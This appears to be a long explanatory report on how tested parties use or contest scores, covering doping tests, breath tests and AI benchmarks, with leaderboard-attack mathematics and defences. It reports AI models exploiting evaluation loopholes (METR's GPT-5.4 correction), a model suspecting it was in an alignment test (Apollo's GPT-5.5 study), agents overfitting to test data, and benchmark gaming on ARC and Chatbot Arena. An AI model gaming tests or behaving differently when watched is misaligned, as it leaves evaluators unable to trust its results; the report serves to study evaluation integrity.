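
In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the highest court in Massachusetts considered drivers who had known their breath-alcohol scores from the start. They did not know that the state's Office of Alcohol Testing, which certified the breath-test machines, had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations during earlier litigation over the machines' reliability.

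About 27,000 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted after tests on the affected machines. The court held that the office's misconduct was egregious and that each of these defendants could rely on that finding without proving it again. If a defendant wins a new trial, prosecutors cannot use the breath result. A defendant who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known about the misconduct.

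Here too, the decisive information was at the fourth level, but the state had withheld it from the defendants. A driver cannot tell from a reading of 0.09 whether the machine had failed its last calibration. The court's remedy did not depend on the reading, so it covers a driver who tested at 0.20 as well as one who tested at 0.09. The reading may still affect whether a defendant can undo a guilty plea, because a driver just over the 0.08 limit had more reason to risk a trial.

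The case also shows a weakness of letting the tester choose which records to release. The office had disclosed some of its calibration records, and a defence expert who saw only the successful ones would have concluded that the machines worked well.

### Passes that did not count

AI developers and evaluators have no court of arbitration, so the closest equivalents are corrections and public arguments. In the clearest example of records changing an AI score, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed passes that the model had gained by exploiting loopholes.

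METR's figure, called a *time horizon*, is the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. A few wrongly counted passes can move it a long way. Suppose that an evaluator sets 20 tasks at each of four lengths (the counts are invented):

| Task length for a person | Passes at first | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 14 | 14 |
| 6 hours | 12 | 10 |
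| 12 hours | 10 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 5 | 5 |

At first the model passes half the tasks at 12 hours. After the reviewers remove six passes, it passes half at 6 hours. The time horizon has halved, although the overall pass rate has fallen only from 51% to 44%. (METR fits a curve to all its results, but the effect is similar.)

Reviewers could not have found the problem from the score of 13 hours. They had to examine how the model completed individual tasks, which is fourth-level information, and they needed a rule about what counts as cheating, which belongs to the fifth level. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

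METR corrected the figure through review, not because of a ruling against the evaluator, so this was not a contested result in the ordinary sense. The correction does show what a developer would need to contest such a figure.

Records can also weaken the conclusion drawn from an undisputed score. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third, which suggests that it would not. But in 52% of these samples, the record of its intermediate reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A model that suspects a test may behave differently outside one, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear that GPT-5.5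 would not underperform deliberately.

In AI evaluation, the developer being tested holds records, such as reasoning traces, that the evaluator has to ask for, whereas in drug testing the laboratory holds the records and the athlete asks for them. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. Without that access, an evaluator might be unable to check its own score, while the developer could check it.

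### A test of election answers

In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a dispute over a published AI score. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

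Anthropic objected to the setup. Part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers connect Claude to their own software, and the company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. (Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers.)

Anthropic already had its raw score, but the score was no use for this objection. The relevant information was about the method, namely which version of Claude had answered which questions and with which safeguards. If the safeguards made a large difference, the error rate of one in three would be accurate for the developer version but would still mislead voters, who mostly use the ordinary website or app.

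Separate error rates for the two interfaces would test the objection if there were enough questions. If each version answered a different set of 100 questions and got about a third of them wrong, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points, so "comparable" results could hide a real difference. Asking both versions the same questions and publishing the answers side by side would be more informative, because readers could see which answers changed.

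### Which disputes become public

In these disputes the score rarely identified the fault. Veerpalu needed to know how WADA had set its cutoff, the Massachusetts drivers needed to know about the calibration failures, and Anthropic complained about the test setup. The score was more useful for showing whether a fault could have changed the result, especially when the reading was near the cutoff.

That finding comes from a small and unusual set of cases. FIS told Veerpalu's arbitrators that more than 10,000 growth hormone tests had produced 12 positives. Four of those athletes admitted using the drug, one had a medical exemption, three accepted the result without protest and four cases were still open. So at least three of the 12 never challenged the evidence. Veerpalu's lawyers suggested that some athletes had confessed in the hope of a shorter ban, or could not afford a challenge.

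Published rulings are an even worse guide to how often a retest overturns a result, because an athlete whose B sample is negative usually has no need to appeal. The B sample confirmed the A sample for Veerpalu, Sinkewitz, Lallukka and Landis, but Veerpalu's lawyers mentioned another Estonian athlete whose clean B sample had cleared her. Counting appeal rulings would miss most athletes like her and make retests look less useful than they are.

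The evidence about scores has the same problem. The athletes and drivers in these cases knew their numbers, so the rulings cannot show how many people accepted a borderline result because they saw only the word "positive". AI disputes are even harder to count, because if a developer persuades an evaluator to correct a score before publication, there may be no public record of the original score.

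## How much a tested party can learn about a test from its scores

Testers that withhold scores often say they are protecting the test. There is a mathematical limit to how much scores can reveal about a test, which depends on how many items the test has, how often the tested party gets a result, and how much the tester reports each time.

### What one score can reveal

Information theory measures information in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a report that can take N different values carries at most log2(N) bits. A test of 100 pass-or-fail items has 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so one score carries at most

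log2(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

A label of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit.

The answer key to 100 yes-or-no questions holds 100 bits. A tested party needs at least 16 scores to be certain of working out the whole key, because 15 scores carry at most 99.9 bits. If it sees only pass-or-fail labels, it needs at least 100 of them. For a test with 10,000 questions, the key holds 10,000 bits and each score carries at most 13.3, so the minimum rises to 753 scores.

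Real results usually contain less information than the maximum. Someone who guesses on 100 true-or-false questions will almost always score between 35 and 65, and learns about 4.4 bits on average from the exact score. If the cutoff is 60, about 97% of guessers fail. Because a guesser already expects to fail, learning only whether they passed gives them about 0.19 bits on average.

Bits measure only what a party learns about the test, not what it learns about its own distance from the cutoff.

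### Voting among random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that turns many scores into a high mark without any skill. They wrote about machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions again and again and a public leaderboard shows how each submission scored. This version for a 100-item yes-or-no test follows Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*:

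1. Fill in 100 answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Invert every sheet that scores below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet with 46 right answers becomes a sheet with 54.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the sheets now give.

A random sheet gets 50 answers right on average, but most sheets miss 50 by a few. The average distance from 50 is

50 × C(100, 50) / 2^100 ≈ 50 × 0.0796 ≈ 3.98

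where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100. After the second step, the average sheet therefore has about 54 right answers, and any given answer on it is right with probability 0.54.

For any single item, the number of sheets with the right answer averages 53.98, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 4.98. The vote is wrong only if that number falls below 50, which is 3.98 / 4.98 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution, 79% of values are above that point, so the vote gets about 79% of the items right, though the same guesser would still get 50% on new questions.

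The attack is much weaker on a longer test. With 10,000 items, a random sheet's score differs from half by about 40 answers on average, so inverting the sheets that score below half raises the chance of a right answer to only 0.504. The expected vote on each item then favors the right answer by 0.08 standard deviations, and the majority vote scores about 53%.

In general, *k* sheets on *n* items put the vote about √(2*k* / (π*n*)) standard deviations ahead, which gives these expected scores:

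| Sheets submitted | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 79% | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 79% | 60% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 79% |

Zheng ran the attack on 1,000 items, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, as the formula predicts. The first row matters most for a party that wants its score for one dispute. A single score lets a guesser improve only from 50% to 54% on a 100-item test, so the danger comes from repeated submissions.

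Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works on a test of *n* items if each reported score is within 1/√*n* of the real one, which is 10 percentage points for 100 items. They also simulated it on 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score improved steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

Hiding the questions does not stop the attack either. A developer could build 100 models that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same question, then submit a model that answers by taking their vote. But the attack only works if guesses are right fairly often. Random attempts to break into a computer system almost never succeed, so an evaluation made up of such tasks would yield almost no correct guesses to combine.

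### When the tester reports only "pass"

Suppose that the tester reports only whether each sheet reached 60. A random sheet does so with probability 0.0284, so about three of the 100 sheets pass. Those three have 61.4 right answers on average. For any item, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

0.614³ + 3 × 0.614² × 0.386 ≈ 0.67

Their vote therefore scores about 67%, compared with 79% when the guesser sees every score. Withholding the scores reduces what the guesser can learn but doesn't prevent learning altogether. A guesser who wants only the label doesn't need to vote, because there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 100 random sheets passes.

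How much the label protects the test depends on the cutoff. The attack with full scores used only whether each sheet scored above or below half. If the cutoff were 50, the guesser could learn that from the label, and the vote would score 79% again.

An attacker who can change one answer at a time could do even better. He would need about 35 random sheets to find one that passes. He could then change its answers one by one until the label changed to "fail". He would then know that the previous sheet had scored exactly 60. If he changed a single answer on that sheet, "fail" would mean that the original answer was right and "pass" that it was wrong. He would have the whole key after roughly 150 submissions. The same method takes about 100 with full scores, so hiding the scores adds only about 50 submissions.

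Zheng describes a similar attack on a leaderboard that shows ranks but no scores. The attacker opens two accounts and changes one answer at a time. When one account overtakes the other, he knows the last change was correct. Both attacks require the attacker to choose his answer to each item. A developer that cannot tell the hidden tasks apart cannot change just one answer.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence that reports a score only when it clearly beats the party's previous best. They call it the Ladder, and it works like this:

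1. The tester chooses a step size, such as 5 percentage points.
2. It scores each submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the last reported one by more than the step size, the tester reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the last reported score.

Six submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Actual score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62 | 60 |
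| Second | 64 | 60 |
| Third | 58 | 60 |
| Fourth | 69 | 70 |
| Fifth | 71 | 70 |
| Sixth | 76 | 75 |

The Ladder hides small differences between scores, so the party cannot tell that its third submission was worse than its second. The vote attack depends on those differences. Random sheets also beat the record less often as it rises. Even without a minimum step, only about five of 100 random sheets would beat all the earlier ones, which leaves the attacker very few to combine.

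More generally, reporting only clear improvements also limits how much the scores can reveal about the test. With a step of 5 points, the reported score can change at most 21 times, however many submissions the party makes. The remaining reports just repeat the previous score, so a list of the changes is enough to reconstruct the whole history. By Blum and Hardt's count, the history of 1,000 submissions fits in about 360 bits, while 1,000 full scores on a 100-item test could carry 6,660 bits.

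The Ladder promises less than an ordinary leaderboard tries to deliver. Earlier work had shown, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, that no practical method can keep every score accurate once a party has made many more than *n*² submissions, each chosen in the light of earlier results. The Ladder avoids this limit by promising accuracy only for the best score so far. If *k* is the number of submissions, its error is at most of the order of

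(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

With ordinary scores, the vote attack produces an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster as submissions accumulate. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*).

These formulas leave out constants, but actual margins can be calculated from the proof. On a test of 10,000 items with a step of 5 points, the reported best will, with 95% confidence, be within 16 points of the true best after 1,000 submissions and within 18 points after 100,000. If the test returned ordinary scores, a guesser could gain about 10 points from 1,000 submissions and 49 from 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a moderate number of submissions but very useful for an enormous number. On a test of 100 items it is nearly useless, since even with the best step size the margin after 1,000 submissions is about 80 points.

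The Ladder did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Under the vote attack on 4,000 answers, it showed only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs, and the rankings hardly changed. (For these experiments they used a version that sets the step size automatically, by testing whether each improvement is statistically significant. Zheng found a way to beat that version by swapping two answers at a time.)

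A party with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because each account has its own record to beat. If it opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng also calculates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a tester needs about 1,000 items to safely report scores to the nearest 10 points and about a million to report them to the nearest point. Few AI evaluators have that many tasks. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that adding randomness reduces the error from the order of *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4). With 10,000 items, this roughly halves the error if the constants are similar.

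The Ladder suits a tested party that disputes its first result, because it always reports the first score, at least in rounded form, and restricts only later ones. It is less suitable when a later version fails. The developer would see its earlier, better score again and would not know how badly the new version had done.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed another defence in 2015, the *reusable holdout*. The party measures its model on data it already has. The tester then measures the model on a holdout set and compares the two figures. If they roughly agree, the tester repeats the party's own figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the holdout figure with a little random noise added, and counts this against a fixed allowance of corrections.

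Suppose the threshold is about 5 points and a model scores 90% on the developer's data. If it scores 88% on the holdout set, the developer is told "90%" and learns only that its figure was roughly right. If it scores 78%, the developer might be told "79%", which uses up one correction. Honest developers rarely need corrections, so they can use the same holdout set many times.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the principle behind both defences, which is that a result on reused data remains reliable as long as only a limited amount of information from the data could have influenced the party's choices. The reusable holdout would be awkward in a dispute, though, because a developer that fails by two points needs its actual score, and the noise it adds could be as large as that margin.

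### What happened on Kaggle

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) checked 120 machine learning competitions on Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, and found little sign that repeated testing had ruined them. If scores leak this much, it should have ruined many.

Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit answers for the whole set, but until the deadline they see only their scores on the public part. Scores on the private part then determine the winner. Entrants who had fitted their models to the public part would score higher on it than on the private part.

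The researchers looked at competitions with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private results were usually close, and even among the top 10% of submissions the gap was typically less than one percentage point. Five competitions had much larger gaps, but all had other problems. One had not split its data properly, another had taken its roughly 4,000 items from only seven people, and the other three had public or private sets of only 90 to 209 items. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

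*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by research showing that reusing tests had done so little harm. It also cites a study that tested image-recognition models on newly collected pictures and found that their ranking stayed much the same.

### How both can be true

The vote attack shows what a determined attacker could do, and the Kaggle study shows what ordinary competitors did. Several things separate the two.

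One explanation is the size of the tests. The most popular competition in the study received 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public items. If one attacker had made all of them on a yes-or-no test of that size, the vote would have scored only about 62%. But size cannot be the whole explanation. A speech recognition challenge received 24,263 submissions on just 3,171 public items, and among its best submissions, private scores were about one point higher than public scores.

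The entrants also used real skill. A random guesser can improve only by exploiting the scores, while a competent team usually gains more from building a better model. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) illustrates this by running an attack on data from a real prediction challenge. Full disclosure of scores led to strong overfitting when the answers were shuffled so that there was nothing to predict, but only moderate overfitting with the real answers.

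Another reason is that entrants may use much less of the score than they receive. Blum and Hardt point out that a competitor who checks only whether the latest version is well ahead of the previous best behaves as if the Ladder were in place. Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents that did machine learning research on eight datasets. Some agents saw a full score for every model they tried, while others were told only whether it had beaten their previous best (one bit). The one-bit agents did as well or slightly better on held-back data for all eight datasets, and the agents with full scores did not overfit.

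The researchers then tested how much the agents' successful methods had depended on the test data. Another AI model summarised each method in 32 tokens, about two dozen words, and the researchers gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen any scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original or beat it. A summary that short can't hold hundreds of test answers, so the methods must have worked mostly because they were good.

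This experiment supports both disclosing scores and withholding them, because the full scores did no harm and the agents managed well without them.

This evidence is only partly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting through repeated adjustment of a model's settings, which some researchers call *overtuning*, in about 40% of the runs it examined. Kaggle's entrants had little reason to attack the public leaderboard, because the private one decided who got the prize. A developer that can sell its model only if the model passes has a much stronger incentive to attack the test, especially if the score it sees also decides the result.

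*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants, as Kaggle does, only on items for which the tester has never reported a score. An AI evaluator could do the same by giving a developer exact scores on one set of tasks during development and basing the official result on a separate set.

### Ten thousand attempts at 100 puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of abstract reasoning, has faced this problem with a small test. Each puzzle in its first two benchmarks shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In announcing the results of its 2024 competition, ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged "some risk of overfitting" because its private set had only 100 tasks, had not changed since 2019, and had received submissions "on the order of 10,000". (The announcement also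 counts 17,789 entries in the 2024 competition alone, so the total may have been higher.)

The vote attack would be useless here, because a random grid is almost never the right answer. Selection is the more likely problem. Suppose a team writes 100 versions of a program, each able to solve half of all such puzzles, and their successes and failures are independent. On 100 tasks, the best version would score about 62 or 63 by luck, and the team might enter it believing it was better than the others. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of a program tend to fail on the same puzzles. Selection can also occur when a developer tests many models privately before publishing one on a leaderboard.

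For the second version of its benchmark, the foundation used separate tasks for feedback and for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the 2025 competition saw their scores on a "semi-private" set of 120 tasks, while a separate private set of 120 decided the final ranking. Teams submitted 15,154 entries that year, so the semi-private set was heavily used, but teams could learn nothing directly about the private set from the scores they saw. The third version consists of interactive games. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that it has 55 semi-private games, as well as private ones that determine the final scores.

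ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out its present safeguards for commercial models:

- Developers must agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tasks.
- The foundation releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.
- It publishes a score from a single run and does not average several.
- It tells developers that its tests are "Not a Development Tool", so they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.
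- If it finds that someone has targeted the test, it can remove the result, announce publicly that it has done so, and ban the offender.

The foundation also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so those scores are more likely to be inflated. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may be leaking too. For outside submissions to the second version, the foundation accepts a new score only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points.

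A 3-point limit is strict for only 120 tasks. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 120 chosen independently has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Even if its public score were exactly 50%, its score on the 120 tasks would differ from that by more than 3 points about half the time. Matching the two sets for difficulty should reduce the variation, but an honest entrant could still fail the check by chance.

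### Leakage over repeated evaluations

A developer can also learn which kinds of task an evaluator tends to use. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the evaluator wants models to do well on everything that matters to society but can test only part of it. If the evaluator announces its tasks, the developer trains for those and neglects the rest. If it keeps its pool of tasks secret and draws from it at random, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up.

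This works well once. When the evaluator repeats the exercise, the developer sees which tasks it has drawn and gradually learns its habits. Suppose that the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and that there are *F* tasks in the world. Truong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss to society is at most a share of its ceiling equal to

*kt* / (*kt* + *F*)

The evaluator could reveal less by drawing fewer tasks, but its scores would then be noisier. With monthly tests for a year and 400 tasks in all, the choice looks like this:

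| Tasks per round | Tasks drawn in a year | Limit on the loss | Noise, compared with a one-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 11% of the ceiling | 50% |
| 32 | 384 | 49% of the ceiling | 18% |

A tested party that wants to dispute a result would prefer the less noisy score, from which it could also learn more about the test before being tested again.

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep changing the pool. It would look for important abilities that it has neglected, for example through users' complaints, and add tasks that cover them. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing if the pool stayed the same, but rose at first and then fell if the evaluator corrected the pool regularly. Faster correction also made it safer to use more tasks per round. In practice, evaluators can be slow. HELM, a benchmark collection from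 Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

The developer in this model sees the tasks, so the results do not show that an aggregate score would reveal the evaluator's habits. But a developer may see the tasks even if the evaluator discloses no score. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. Data-retention agreements might help, as might technical arrangements like Google DeepMind's pilot, in which the developer could not see the evaluator's prompts.

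Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They cite the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a model. A party in a dispute could use the published material to argue that the test measures the wrong thing, but not to show that a particular answer was marked incorrectly.

### Item-level results and transcripts

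Item-level results reveal far more than an aggregate score. If a guesser answers "yes" to all 100 questions on a yes/no test, a score of 47 shows only that 47 of the correct answers are "yes". Item-level results show which ones, and so reveal the whole answer key after one submission. They provide up to 100 bits of information, compared with 6.7 for the score.

On tasks that are harder to guess, a developer can't get the solutions from a list of failures, but it can learn where to aim its training if it can identify the tasks. A transcript reveals more, because it usually contains the task and the model's attempt, and sometimes a working solution that the developer could train on. SecureBio's practice of giving developers only summary statistics therefore makes sense.

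Bertran and colleagues gave some AI agents the test examples and told them to maximise their test score at all costs. The agents soon began training on those examples. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new best test score, that score was more than 10% better than its score on held-back data. The agents that saw only their scores did not overfit. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing the examples, because the agents that saw them also had more aggressive instructions, and some of their test sets were smaller or contained deliberate errors that rewarded memorising. But an agent that saw only its score could not have trained on the examples, whatever its instructions.

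A developer may still need such records to find faults in a test, as with the ten tasks that were missing files. An evaluator could release only the disputed transcripts and then retire those tasks, losing ten tasks instead of the whole test.

### Training without any score

A developer can also do better on a test by training on similar material, even if it never sees its score. Chollet and colleagues believe that this has happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, accidentally or on purpose. ARC stores each grid as rows of numbers, with a different number for each colour. When the team tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions did not mention ARC or explain the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

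The public tasks are available to everyone, and if they resemble the private ones closely enough, a capable model can learn from them how to do the private ones, even if nobody leaks the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this had raised the scores. They responded by changing the format of the test, since keeping the results secret would have made no difference.

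## Whether tested parties have used scores to beat tests

A determined guesser could work out much of a small test from its scores, but Kaggle's competitors mostly did not do this. The incentives to beat a test are stronger in elite sport, commercial AI and banking, where a better result can be worth a medal, a lead over rivals or billions of dollars in capital. A party in these fields might beat a test by using its score, taking the test many times or knowing how the test works, and withholding the score is a good remedy only for the first of these.

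### An athlete's own blood values

The Athlete Biological Passport records an athlete's blood and urine values over time to detect the changes that doping causes in the body, which can outlast the drug itself. The International Testing Agency's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* describes three parts: one for blood manipulation, one for steroids and swapped samples, and one for growth hormone. Veerpalu's growth hormone limits came from other people's readings, but the passport compares each athlete's results with his or her own earlier ones.

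One of the blood measures is the OFF score. It combines haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, with the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, or newly made. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained*, a leaflet from the body that polices doping in athletics, gives the formula:

OFF score = haemoglobin × 10 − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 14.5 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre and 1% reticulocytes, which are new red cells, scores 145 − 60 = 85. If haemoglobin rises to 15.5 and reticulocytes fall to 0.5%, the score rises to about 113. A body with more red cells than it needs makes fewer new ones, so high haemoglobin with few reticulocytes can indicate a transfusion or the use of EPO, a drug that stimulates red cell production. Altitude training and blood loss also affect the score. Three experts therefore review any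 abnormal profile, and the athlete faces a sanction only if all three agree that doping is the only possible explanation.

Devriendt, Chokoshvili and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do athletes have a right to access data* that athletes could look up these blood values in ADAMS, the online system that anti-doping bodies use. The Athletics Integrity Unit also tells athletes this in a leaflet, but the leaflet is undated, so access may have changed since.

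The case for access is that the values describe the athlete's own body, can reveal disease and may become evidence against the athlete. Devriendt and colleagues compared the passport with medical and forensic data and concluded that protecting the passport matters most. They worried mainly that athletes could use the values to develop doping methods that the passport would miss. Devriendt, Chokoshvili and Borry wrote in a second article, *The athlete biological passport* (2019), that athletes could monitor the effects of their own doping.

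They also objected to access because journalists might press athletes to publish their values, and an athlete who declined would look guilty. Athletes might also treat the passport as a free health check and read too much into it. The Athletics Integrity Unit, by contrast, recommends the passport as a "health screen" that can help athletes notice anaemia, infection or overtraining.

Devriendt and colleagues proposed two ways of delaying disclosure. A delay makes the values much less useful for adjusting a doping programme, and it does little harm to an accused athlete if the values arrive in time to prepare a defence. A delay is worse for an athlete who is ill, because a warning about anaemia is of little use months later, but a doctor could pass on urgent findings separately.

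The fear that athletes will tune their doping to their passport values is plausible, but it is a prediction. Withholding the values would only partly prevent this, because athletes can have their haemoglobin and reticulocytes measured at ordinary medical laboratories. The best-documented case of doping tuned to a test did not depend on official scores.

### East Germany's tests before travel

East Germany gave performance-enhancing drugs to more than 2,000 athletes a year at the height of its state programme. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) reconstructs the programme from secret theses, research reports and files of the Stasi, the security police. Many of the athletes were minors, and coaches told some of them that the steroids were vitamins. The state was therefore the party using the test results, and the athletes were often its victims.

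In 1977 the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive at a competition in Helsinki. After that, every East German athlete had to give a urine sample before leaving for an international event with drug testing. A laboratory in Kreischa analysed the samples and sent coded results to Manfred Höppner, the deputy head of the state's sports medicine service, and to other officials. They stopped athletes who tested positive from travelling, including some prominent ones. The International Olympic Committee had accredited the laboratory to catch doping, but according to Franke and Berendonk it was mainly used to help East German athletes avoid detection.

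For synthetic steroids, the officials needed only a "positive" or "negative" to decide who could travel. For testosterone, which the body also makes, they used a number, the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, as in Landis's case. Anti-doping laboratories treated a ratio above 6 as a sign of doping. Before the 1989 European swimming championships, the Kreischa laboratory measured ratios between 8.8 and 17 in four leading swimmers. Officials were confident that all four would be below 6 by the time they competed, because researchers had studied how the ratio falls. They could not have made that forecast if the laboratory had reported only "positive".

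None of the doped athletes failed an international test after 1977, but the pre-travel tests were not the only reason. Höppner, who sat on international doping control committees, told the Stasi that he had covered up positive results and swapped athletes' urine samples himself.

Other countries' athletes may also have adjusted their doping to stay under the cutoff. The 1980 Moscow Olympics had no test for testosterone, and when a laboratory in Cologne examined leftover urine from the Games, 7.1% of the women's samples had ratios above 6. Such ratios became rare once the Olympic authorities introduced a test. That could mean that fewer athletes were using testosterone or that more were staying under the limit. For East Germany, the files support the second explanation, since the state's scientists had found ways to keep athletes' ratios below 6 before the test came into use.

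The international authorities could not have prevented this by hiding athletes' official scores. East Germany had its own laboratory, knew the method and the cutoff, and could test its athletes as often as it liked. It also knew when the official test would take place. An unannounced test removes that last advantage, and Franke and Berendonk connect the first such tests, in 1989, with a sharp drop in the best results in women's throwing events. The 1996 Olympic champion in the women's shot put would have come sixth in 1980. (The East German state also collapsed soon after the tests began, so they were not the only cause.)

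### Twenty-seven entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method then converts the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

Some developers entered many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the same three months. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena.

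How much Meta could gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's operator, gave a much smaller one. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. This makes it possible to work out how widely the scores would have to vary to produce each estimate:

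| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

The estimates therefore differ mostly because they assume different amounts of variation. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen their amount arbitrarily. LMArena's own figure is close to what luck alone would produce. If each version receives 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, its win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the Arena scale. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also assumes that some versions are truly better than others, so part of what a developer gains by picking a better version reflects real quality.

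In a small experiment on the real leaderboard, the researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If Meta's 27 versions had all been identical and each score equally uncertain, the best would have beaten the average by about 22 points through luck.

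The researchers entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Both versions had been strong candidates for release, so a developer choosing between them could easily have picked the lower-scoring one and ranked nine places lower.

#### Choosing, and training on, what voters like

Meta benefited here mainly from repeated access. To choose among 27 versions, it needed to know only which one ranked first, so it would have made the same choice if it had seen the ranking without the scores. If it had been allowed only one entry, it could not have used the exact score to choose among versions.

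Developers could also learn what users ask. A developer that serves its own model to the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the Arena's.

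The clearest sign of tuning came from Meta. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged using a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version scored much worse when Meta entered it.

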